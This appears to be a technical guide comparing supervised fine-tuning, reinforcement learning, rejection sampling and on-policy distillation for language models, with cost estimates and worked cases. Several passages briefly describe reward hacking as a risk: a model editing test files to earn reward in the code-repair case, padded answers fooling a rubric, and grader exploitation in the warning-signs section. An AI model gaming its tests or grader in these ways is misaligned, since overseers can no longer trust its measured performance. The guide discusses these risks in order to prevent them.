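Before RL, a weak model needs enough SFT to succeed sometimes. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, which saw little mathematics in pretraining, on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. When RL began, the model already earned about 60 per cent of the available reward. Two methods that instead introduced the same solutions during RL started near zero, and neither exceeded 30 per cent in 500 steps.

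Beyond that point, more SFT can make the final model worse. Yu and colleagues review two studies in which early SFT checkpoints made better starting points for RL than later ones. They also report that in models that reason about images, SFT before RL helped weak base models but could harm strong ones. A strong model already succeeds often enough to learn from scores, and training it to copy examples may replace its own effective reasoning with someone else's.

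The SFT model with the highest score is not necessarily the best starting point for RL. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned models on logic puzzles with a range of SFT losses, then gave them all identical RL. The ranking changed considerably. One loss, which trained only on tokens to which the model already assigned fairly high probability, gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base the best score before RL and the worst afterwards, below ordinary SFT.

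Zhang and colleagues blame the difference between the text in the demonstrations and the text the model writes during RL. Suppose that after some token the demonstrator usually continues in a way that works, but the model hardly ever does. SFT makes that token more likely, and during RL the model then writes it and goes wrong. Their remedy, called PEAR, multiplies the loss on token t by

Gₜ = γ^(T−t) × the product, over all later tokens j, of π(yⱼ) / μ(yⱼ)

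Here T is the length of the demonstration, μ is the model that wrote it, π is the model in training, and γ is a constant of at most 1 that limits the effect of distant tokens. If μ would write the rest of the text with probability 0.72 and π with probability 0.02, the weight is about 0.03 before the γ factor. In the best cases, PEAR raised the pass rate after RL on the puzzles from 13 to 38 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and pass@8 on AIME 2025 from 5 to 35 per cent for a small distilled model.

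Choosing a checkpoint without running RL from each one is harder. Yu and colleagues cite a proposal to use the loss on held-out demonstrations, or pass@k at large k, instead of accuracy. These measures can favour very different checkpoints. In *TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose throughout SFT, from 56.5 per cent at step 1,000 to 62.4 per cent at step 5,000, but its held-out loss was lowest at step 1,000 and had more than doubled by step 5,000. Choosing by accuracy would mean using the last checkpoint, while choosing by held-out loss would mean using the one from step 1,000. Khan and colleagues did not run RL from both, so we can't tell from this example which choice is better. Zhang and colleagues found that pass@k at large k did not always predict the ranking after RL either.

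### A software bug in the baselines

Several methods from 2025 combine SFT and RL in one training stage, since the two may have complementary strengths. LUFFY puts demonstrations among the rollouts in a GRPO group. ReLIFT alternates RL with SFT on problems that the model fails. SRFT adds the two losses together in every batch. Prefix-RFT gives the model the start of a demonstration and has it write the rest. HPT switches to SFT when every rollout fails. Their papers reported better results than SFT followed by RL.

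Limozin and colleagues traced much of this advantage to errors in the software used for the SFT baselines. A GPU often can't hold a whole batch, so the software splits it into smaller pieces, adds up their gradients and then makes one update. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, can save GPU memory by making the update in the computer's main memory. From September 2024, a misplaced line of code let only the first piece's gradient reach main memory. Training would not have crashed, but with eight pieces per batch, seven eighths of the demonstrations would have had no effect.

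OpenRLHF, another library, made a smaller error in averaging the loss. It averaged within each piece, then took the average of the results. If one piece has 1,000 response tokens and another has 10,000, each token in the shorter piece counts ten times as much.

With both bugs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3 on six benchmarks after SFT. Correcting the averaging alone raised this to 49.1, correcting the update alone raised it to 53.4, and correcting both raised it to 54.0. SFT with independent software that had neither bug gave 53.8. The combined methods ran on that independent software, so the main bug had weakened only the baselines they were compared with.

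Limozin and colleagues then repeated the comparison on mathematics:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six tests | Llama-3.1-8B, five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | – |
| Corrected SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best combined method | 53.2 (SRFT) | 21.5 (HPT) |

The 50-step version is the fairest comparison, because the combined methods had no separate SFT stage. The 50-step version took 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT. On three tests outside mathematics, SRFT still led with 62.5, compared with 59.9 for SFT plus 500 steps of RL.

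The bugs don't explain every weak baseline. SRFT's paper used a learning rate for SFT ten times lower than the others, among other changes, and these settings alone lowered the baseline's score by 5.5 points. Limozin and colleagues could not check the original SFT set-up for ReLIFT and HPT. They tested only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained only on mathematics, and nobody in these papers tried a combined method on top of a good SFT model. The correction removes the evidence that mixing beats the usual order, but mixing might still help as a later stage.

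### Rejection sampling

R1's third stage relied on rejection sampling. The algorithm is short:

1. Have the model write several responses to each prompt.
2. Score them and discard the wrong ones.
3. Run SFT on the rest.
4. If desired, repeat with the updated model.

With rewards of 0 and 1, this is closely related to the policy gradient. Let p be the model's pass rate on a prompt. Wrong responses drop out of the sum, which leaves

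∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = p × (the average of ∇log π(y) over the model's correct responses)

The average on the right is the SFT update on correct responses, so for a single prompt the two methods' updates have the same direction and differ only by the factor p. In the toy model p is 0.4, which is why fine-tuning on the filtered responses gave an update 2.5 times as large.

Over many prompts, whether the SFT and RL gradients match depends on how many correct responses the developer keeps for each prompt. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at each of two problems and has pass rates of 90 and 10 per cent. Keeping every correct response gives about nine from the easy problem and one from the hard one. These proportions supply the missing factor p, so the SFT gradient, summed over the kept responses, is on average proportional to the RL gradient. Keeping just one correct response per problem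 gives the hard problem nine times as much relative weight as RL would. The developer may want this, but it changes the objective. The match also depends on sampling responses from the current model, so on a stored set it holds only for the first update.

Leaving out the wrong responses does not change the expected gradient, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't. It does make each update noisier. Suppose ten rollouts from the toy model contain six of A, four of B and, by chance, none of the rare correct answer C. The total push on the three logits is then

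copying the correct responses: 4 × (−0.6, +0.7, −0.1) = (−2.4, +2.8, −0.4)

using the failures too, with a baseline of 0.4: (−2.4, +2.4, 0)

Copying lowers C's probability just because C was not sampled, whereas in GRPO the penalties on A exactly offset this loss. Copying also keeps training on prompts that the model always gets right, so it keeps favouring whichever wordings were sampled. GRPO makes no update on those prompts.

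Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, compared one round of rejection sampling with online reinforcement learning. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B write four answers to each of 100,000 problems and kept about 140,000 correct ones. SFT on these answers raised the model's average score on five mathematics tests from 15.9 to 24.0, while online training reached 28.7 with PPO and 32.0 with GRPO. Unlike SFT, both online methods used fresh samples and also learned from incorrect answers, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered more.

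Khan and colleagues dropped the scorer. Their method first runs SFT and saves ten checkpoints, each of which answers every training prompt. A new copy of the original model then trains on a mixture of these answers, right or wrong, and the original demonstrations, which make up a quarter of the examples. On competition mathematics, this gave about the same accuracy on a single attempt as SFT (62.8 against 62.4 per cent), but its pass@100 was 74 per cent, equal to GRPO's and above SFT's 66. GRPO still retained older abilities better.

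### On-policy distillation

Rejection sampling gives a whole response one verdict. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model grades every token of what the student wrote. Thinking Machines Lab uses the reverse KL divergence, which for a response y of T tokens has the loss

Σₜ [log π_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

averaged over responses that the student samples. One update has four steps:

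1. The student writes a batch of responses, and the software stores the probability of each token.
2. The teacher reads each response in a single pass and computes its own probability for every token.
3. Each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. The student makes an ordinary RL update with these advantages.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is log 0.1, or −2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is log 3, or +1.1. The method scores each token separately and does not account for its effect on later tokens. Thinking Machines Lab found that accounting for those effects did not help.

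One of the lab's examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading lines of thought. It gave almost no penalty to the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier tokens. A program checking the answer would have given every token the same penalty.

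The lab's 2025 cost comparison started with results from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen3 models, who had continued from a student that had already copied a teacher's text:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's text | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Then online RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation, instead of RL | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

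Thinking Machines Lab tried something similar with Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought the model to 60 per cent on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then brought it to 70 per cent. The lab estimated that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70 per cent. Distillation used 9 times fewer operations than SFT would have needed if the teacher's text for SFT already existed, and about 30 times fewer if the teacher still had to generate it. These ratios assume that the SFT trend continues to five times the data, which the lab calls optimistic for SFT.

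The comparison with RL favors distillation because distillation started with a teacher already trained to do the task, while RL had to discover what works. The 1,800 hours don't include training that teacher. The student also gets no feedback on text it never writes, which is one reason to begin with SFT. Thinking Machines Lab calls the teacher's grades "unhackable", since a student can score well only by writing what the teacher would probably write. That protects against tricks that fool a scorer, but the student will still copy the teacher's faults.

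In 2026, developers found a larger role for on-policy distillation. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes a recipe that Xiaomi introduced with its MiMo-V2-Flash model. Developers first give one model general SFT, then use further SFT and RL to turn each of several copies into a specialist in one field, such as mathematics or programming. Finally, a single student learns from all the specialists by on-policy distillation. RL thus helps train the teachers, and the model that people use gets its final skills from the teachers' grades of its outputs. According to Lambert, DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and OpenAI's latest GPT models also use this recipe.

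A single update can also combine a teacher's grades with rewards. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes training software that can use the grades alone or combine them with a GRPO or PPO objective. In a first test without any task reward, a Qwen3.5 student learned its teacher's shorter reasoning and maintained its own performance.

### Reweighted SFT

Wu and colleagues tried to get some of RL's benefits without sampling anything. They start from the view of SFT as a policy gradient, in which the demonstration y* earns a reward of one divided by its current probability and every other response earns zero:

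∇log π(y*) = Σ π(y) × [1(y = y*) / π(y)] × ∇log π(y)

The bracketed term is that reward. Wu and colleagues argue that rewarding unlikely text so heavily makes training unstable and makes the model favour rare wordings too strongly.

They fix this by multiplying the update by π(y*), which cancels the denominator. The result is π(y*) ∇log π(y*) = ∇π(y*), the policy gradient for a reward of 1. In the toy model, the push from copying C shrinks from (−0.6, −0.3, +0.9) to (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09), which is what RL would give if C were the only correct answer.

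The probability of a whole response is far too small to use as a weight, so Wu and colleagues apply the idea to each token. They call the result Dynamic Fine-Tuning, or DFT:

L(θ) = − Σₜ wₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where wₜ is the token's current probability

Training treats wₜ as a constant when computing the gradient, and the change takes one line of code. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests after training on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath.

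| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35.4 when trained with DFT on its own correct answers instead, and 32.0 with GRPO, though the GRPO run used only four rollouts per problem.

The derivation only partly explains DFT's large gains. It assigns one weight to each response, but when Wu and colleagues tried that, the model did no better than before training. The version that works gives less weight to individual unlikely tokens. Training on NuminaMath's solutions also harmed other models in the experiments on generalisation, so part of DFT's advantage may come from learning less from poor demonstrations.

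The same weighting fails when the model needs to learn tokens that it gives a low probability. On Natural Questions, SFT raised the share of correct answers from 31.2 to 36.6 per cent, while DFT lowered it to 30.1. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by working out each method's target probabilities. Ordinary SFT has a target of 1 for the demonstrated token. DFT's target mixes the demonstrated token, with weight w, and the model's current distribution, with weight 1 − w, where w is the token's current probability. A token at 0.5 therefore has a target of 0.75, but a token at 0.01 has a target of about 0.02. A careless word and a fact that the model has never seen can both have low probability, so DFT barely raises either. Xie and colleagues replace the model's current distribution in the target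 with one shifted towards a teacher's, so that the model can still learn from unlikely tokens. This did better than the alternatives in all ten combinations of model and dataset they tried.

DFT's scores also come from a model trained only with SFT. In Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the loss that skipped unlikely tokens produced the best model after SFT but the worst after RL, which is a reason to test methods like DFT again after RL.

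### Which methods need fresh samples?

| Method | New responses from the current model at each update? | What it needs besides prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | Demonstrations |
| DFT | No, only new probabilities for the stored tokens | Demonstrations |
| Copying answers from earlier checkpoints | No | Demonstrations for the first run |
| Rejection sampling | Only to match RL exactly; otherwise once per round | A scorer |
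| On-policy distillation | Yes | A teacher whose token probabilities are available |
| Online RL | Yes | A scorer |
| SFT and RL combined in each batch | Yes | Demonstrations and a scorer |

DFT needs no extra computation to get its new probabilities, since SFT computes them anyway. Rejection sampling lets a developer choose how often to sample new responses. DeepSeek sampled once for R1's third stage and then trained on a fixed dataset, and Chen and colleagues' experiments on forgetting needed new responses only at the start of each pass through the data.

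In both on-policy distillation and online RL, each update must wait for the previous one, though asynchronous sampling can relax this requirement. Distillation involves less waiting because the teacher can grade the start of a response before the student finishes it, while a program that checks the final answer needs the complete response. The recipe with several specialists also saves time because developers can run RL for the mathematics and programming teachers in parallel.

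## Which method should be used for a given task?

Some tasks need no further training. Microsoft (2026) advises developers to first test the existing model on 10 to 100 examples and improve the results as much as they can by rewriting its instructions. If the results still fall short, the following five questions help to choose a training method. Those that take the least work to answer come near the top.

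1. Do good demonstrations exist, or can a stronger model write them? If so, begin with SFT. It costs little to try, and copying R1 did far more for a 32-billion-parameter model than RL did. If the stronger model's token probabilities are available, on-policy distillation is another option. A student may also pick up its teacher's unwanted traits, which Google DeepMind found hard to filter out.
2. Can a program or a judge score responses cheaply and reliably? If not, online RL has nothing sound to train on, and better demonstrations are the way forward.
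3. How often does the model succeed now? Draw 16 samples on each of 100 or more prompts. A mixture of successes and failures favours RL. If the model almost never succeeds, use SFT, easier prompts or partial credit first. If it almost always succeeds, find harder prompts or stop.
4. How long does one rollout take? Suppose that RL needs 200 updates and the developer has two weeks. With no stale rollouts, each rollout can take at most 1.7 hours. With a staleness of up to eight, the limit is about 15 hours. Longer tasks favour SFT, or RL on shorter pieces of the task.
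5. Which earlier abilities must survive? RL is the safer default for a developer who can't test several settings. With time to test them, SFT in small updates may do about as well.

It often makes sense to use SFT first and RL second. A developer who plans to use both should keep some prompts out of the SFT data and save them for RL. If the model has already learned to copy the answers to a prompt during SFT, it may succeed on every attempt during RL and learn little from that prompt.

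### Room for improvement is not enough

A model's low score on a task is not by itself a good reason to run RL. In August 2026, Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* examined when GRPO helps after SFT, using a structured-output task and the public dataset ABO. After controlling for difficulty, the study found that the room for improvement left by a low score was not enough on its own to bring large gains.

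One possible reason is the way GRPO compares rollouts. Suppose two sets of 100 prompts each have an average pass rate of 20 per cent, leaving 80 points of room for improvement. In the first set, the model succeeds one time in five on every prompt. In the second, it always succeeds on 20 prompts and always fails on the other 80. With 16 rollouts per prompt, about 97 per cent of the groups in the first set contain both successes and failures. No group in the second set does, so the model learns nothing from it.

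The average pass rate therefore matters less than the share of prompts with mixed results. If only 20 of 100 prompts have mixed results, GRPO wastes four fifths of its rollouts, and choosing better prompts will probably help more than buying more GPUs. But 16 samples are too few to reject an individual prompt, because a model with a 17 per cent pass rate on it still fails all 16 times about once in 20.

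In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) examined which problems a model gets better at during RL. The post follows a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model through RL on mathematics and groups the 30 AIME 2025 problems by the model's performance before training. At that point, the model failed all 32 attempts at the hard problems and averaged 3.8 per cent on the medium ones and 22.7 per cent on the easy ones.

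Most of the improvement came from the easy problems. The average over all 30 test problems rose steadily, but at the end of training the model still failed most of the hard ones in all 32 attempts. The model did not train on these problems, so a lack of successful rollouts on them can't have directly caused the failures. Still, the result suggests that developers should not count on RL over ordinary prompts to teach a model to solve problems it now always fails.

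### What developers advise

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide sets similar conditions for its RL service. The model must sometimes succeed, and its scores must lie between the minimum and the maximum. Experts working independently should reach the same answer. The task should also be hard to guess, because training rewards any bad reasoning that comes before a lucky guess.

In the guide's worked example, a model reads a company's security policy and answers a question with "yes", "no" or "needs review". Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so a correct label earns only half of the reward. The other half depends on another model's score for a written explanation.

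OpenAI recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred prompts. Microsoft recommends starting with 10 to 100, although in 2025 it described 100 as the starting point. That is enough to find out whether the scorer works, but these recommendations are not evidence that a hundred prompts will teach a broad skill.

The type of task alone doesn't determine whether to use SFT or RL. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* names three good uses for RL: code that must pass tests, extracting facts into a fixed format, and applying complicated rules. But Microsoft lists code, structured output and tool use among the best uses of SFT, while its later guidance recommends RL for tool use and data extraction. Both methods can be right for the same task, because one company may have thousands of correct examples while another has only a program that checks answers.

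Limited access to models now restricts the use of RL in practice. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. The platform offered RL only on o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025. Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning* documentation lists o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5. Developers who want to use RL on another model will mostly need an open-weight model and their own training software.

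### What the same money buys

In 2025, OpenAI charged $100 per hour of RL training. In *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, Jesson compared that service with SFT on three tasks and found that RL cost 100 to 700 times as much on equivalent data.

The first task was to pick out the names of people, places and organisations in a text. RL on 10 examples cost $65 and improved the results. SFT on the same 10 cost 9 cents, and SFT on all 127 available examples cost 41 cents and did better than RL. In the second task, an agent worked at a computer's command line. RL on just two conversations cost $169 and clearly helped, while SFT made the model worse even with all the data. In customer service, SFT did better and RL made the model worse.

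The RL runs trained o4-mini and the SFT runs trained GPT-4.1 mini, so the model may explain some of these differences. The prices are more useful to compare. The $65 spent on RL would have paid for SFT on about 20,000 examples of the first kind, but that many examples weren't available. At $5 each, even 127 hand-written examples would cost $635, about ten times as much as the RL. The cost of people's time will therefore often determine which method is cheaper. RL didn't save that time here, because the judge compared each response with a reference answer.

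To compare the two methods fairly, *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) first found settings that worked for GRPO, then applied them to SFT as closely as possible. GRPO took a lot of compute, was unstable, and brought modest gains. SFT trained reliably and gained more on the target task, but lost more on other tasks. Because the settings were chosen for GRPO, they may have made SFT's losses larger than necessary.

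Developers can estimate the cost of an RL run from logs. OpenAI's guide includes a log from a real 20-step job. One step took about 12 minutes, with nearly four spent on sampling, nearly seven on training and most of the rest on testing. The token counts imply about 500 rollouts per step. If every step took as long, the job would produce 10,000 rollouts in about four hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $400, or 4 cents per rollout, excluding grading. The rollouts averaged 3,400 tokens, and longer ones would cost more.

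The three cases below use assumed prices and times, which a developer should replace with measured ones.

### A company's letter style

We assume the company has 500 approved letters, each with the request it answered. We also assume its editors can say which of two letters sounds more like the company, but can't write down everything that makes it so.

SFT is the clear choice for teaching style or tone, because there are good demonstrations to train on but no good grader. Microsoft advises against using RL for this. OpenAI mentions style as something RL can teach, but RL would need a grader that can score it.

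The company could train on 450 letters and keep 50 for testing. Three passes in batches of 16 would take about 85 updates. At ten times what Jesson paid per example, the run would cost about $15, so the company can afford to try several learning rates and keep the one that best preserves the model's other abilities.

Editors then compare the model's letters with the real ones for the 50 test requests, without knowing which is which. If the two were equally good, editors would prefer each about 25 times. If they prefer the real letters 32 or more times, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing the model with a second one trained on only 225 letters shows whether more examples would help.

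The choice would change if training on 450 letters worked no better than training on 225, editors still preferred the real letters to the model's, and they agreed on which of two model letters was better. Their judgements would then contain something the model had not learned from the demonstrations. A few hundred comparisons would be enough for a first trial of DPO.

### Repairing code with tests

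Suppose there are 1,000 bugs, each with a set of tests, and no stronger model is available to copy. The model fixes 20 per cent of bugs on a single attempt. Each attempt costs 10 cents, including running the tests, and the system stops any attempt that reaches 30 minutes.

Online RL fits this task well because the tests can score each attempt with little effort, and the model already succeeds often enough to learn from those scores. The developer should hold back 100 bugs for evaluation and, for every bug, hide some of the tests from the model. The system should also restore the original test files before scoring so that the model can't earn the reward by editing them.

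Sampling 16 attempts at each of the 900 training bugs produces 14,400 rollouts and costs $1,440. These rollouts provide an estimate of the pass rate and about 2,900 successful repairs. SFT on those repairs is an inexpensive first experiment, and RL is worth its cost only if it outperforms the resulting model.

For RL, assume 32 bugs per batch, 16 rollouts per bug and 200 updates:

32 × 16 × 200 = 102,400 rollouts, costing about $10,200

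If every batch includes an attempt that runs to the time limit, strictly sequential sampling takes 100 hours, or just over four days. Asynchronous sampling could shorten this. A budget limit is sensible either way. Microsoft's service pauses an RL job when training and grading have cost $5,000, which would be about halfway through this job.

The choice would change if the 20 per cent came almost entirely from bugs that the model fixes every time. GRPO would then have almost no groups with both successful and failed attempts to learn from, so programmers would need to write repairs for a few hundred of the other bugs, and the model would need SFT on those repairs before RL. Rewarding the number of tests passed might also help, if failed attempts differ in how many they pass.

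### Advice to patients

Suppose the developer has 1,000 questions from patients and a model that already gives readable answers. Suppose also that a doctor costs $150 an hour and needs 10 minutes to correct a rubric drafted by a model, or 30 minutes to write a full answer.

OpenAI's condition that experts should agree may be met here even though doctors seldom settle on one ideal answer, because RL needs them to agree only about scores, which is easier. Two doctors might write quite different replies to a patient with chest pain and still agree that a given reply failed to mention emergency care.

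RL with a rubric is a reasonable choice, though a less certain one than RL is for code. It did better than SFT on expert answers in the medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues. The rubrics would take 167 hours and cost $25,000, while 1,000 written answers would cost $75,000.

One hundred questions are set aside for testing. With 64 questions per batch, eight rollouts per question and 100 updates, the run produces 51,200 rollouts. At 4 cents per rollout, sampling and training would cost about $2,000. Grading with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would add about $700, at roughly 1.4 cents per rollout. The grading cost is small compared with the cost of the doctors' time, so there's little reason to save money with a weaker judge.

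A padded answer can outscore a careful one, so the rubric also has to penalize dangerous errors heavily. One way is to set the whole reward to zero when an answer contains such an error, which works as long as the judge detects it.

Before training, pairs of doctors should mark the same 100 answers independently, criterion by criterion. Raw agreement can overstate the rubric's reliability, because two doctors who each mark 90 per cent of criteria as met will agree 82 per cent of the time by chance alone. If their actual agreement is hardly higher than that, the rubric is not a reliable scorer and SFT should be used instead. The demonstrations would be answers that at least two doctors had approved, and they need not all follow a single ideal answer. A few hundred would be enough for a first attempt.

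### Warning signs during training

| Sign | What to measure | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while quality falls | Blind comparisons by people, or a stronger judge that training doesn't use | Return to an earlier checkpoint and repair the scorer |
| Groups contain no successes | The share of groups that all fail, separately from those that all succeed | Easier prompts, partial credit or more SFT |
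| Responses become alike | Distinct solutions per prompt, and pass@16 as well as pass@1 | Stop earlier, or reward rare successes more |
| Earlier abilities drop | The same set of older tests at every checkpoint | A lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint |

Falling quality is the hardest of these to see from a training log. OpenAI's service reports the average reward on the training prompts and on a separate validation set. The validation figure is steadier because each training step uses different prompts, but the same grader produces both figures, so both can rise while the model learns to exploit the grader. The service also keeps the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward, which in a bad run may be the ones that exploit the grader most. OpenAI tells developers to read the model's outputs before using it.

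Microsoft gives the example of an agent that calls the wrong tool in a form that still passes a pattern check. Its remedies include using varied test cases from real use, giving separate credit for outcome, tool use and safety, and requiring the agent to complete critical steps, such as looking up a record before changing it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, supports scoring steps as well as results. It found in a controlled setting that rewarding the reasoning process reduced reward hacking.

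When groups contain no successes, the developer should read the raw rollouts before changing the training. A gradual rise in the share of such groups may mean that the prompts are too hard or that the model is getting worse. If rollouts suddenly fail on every prompt, the machine running the tests may simply have broken down. A growing share of groups in which every rollout succeeds is usually a good sign, but the developer will need harder prompts to continue training.

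Less varied responses don't always matter. If pass@1 rises and pass@16 stays level, the model has become more reliable with no measured loss. The reduced variety does matter if pass@16 falls, because 16 attempts are then no longer enough for some problems the model used to solve.

Small drops in scores on older abilities may be noise. For a score of 80 per cent on a 500-question test, the standard error is about 1.8 points, and for the difference between two separate results it is about 2.5 points. A 3-point fall at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of forgetting, but the same fall on several tests, or at several consecutive checkpoints, justifies action. The tests should include written answers and programs, since Joshi and colleagues found much larger losses on these than on multiple-choice questions.
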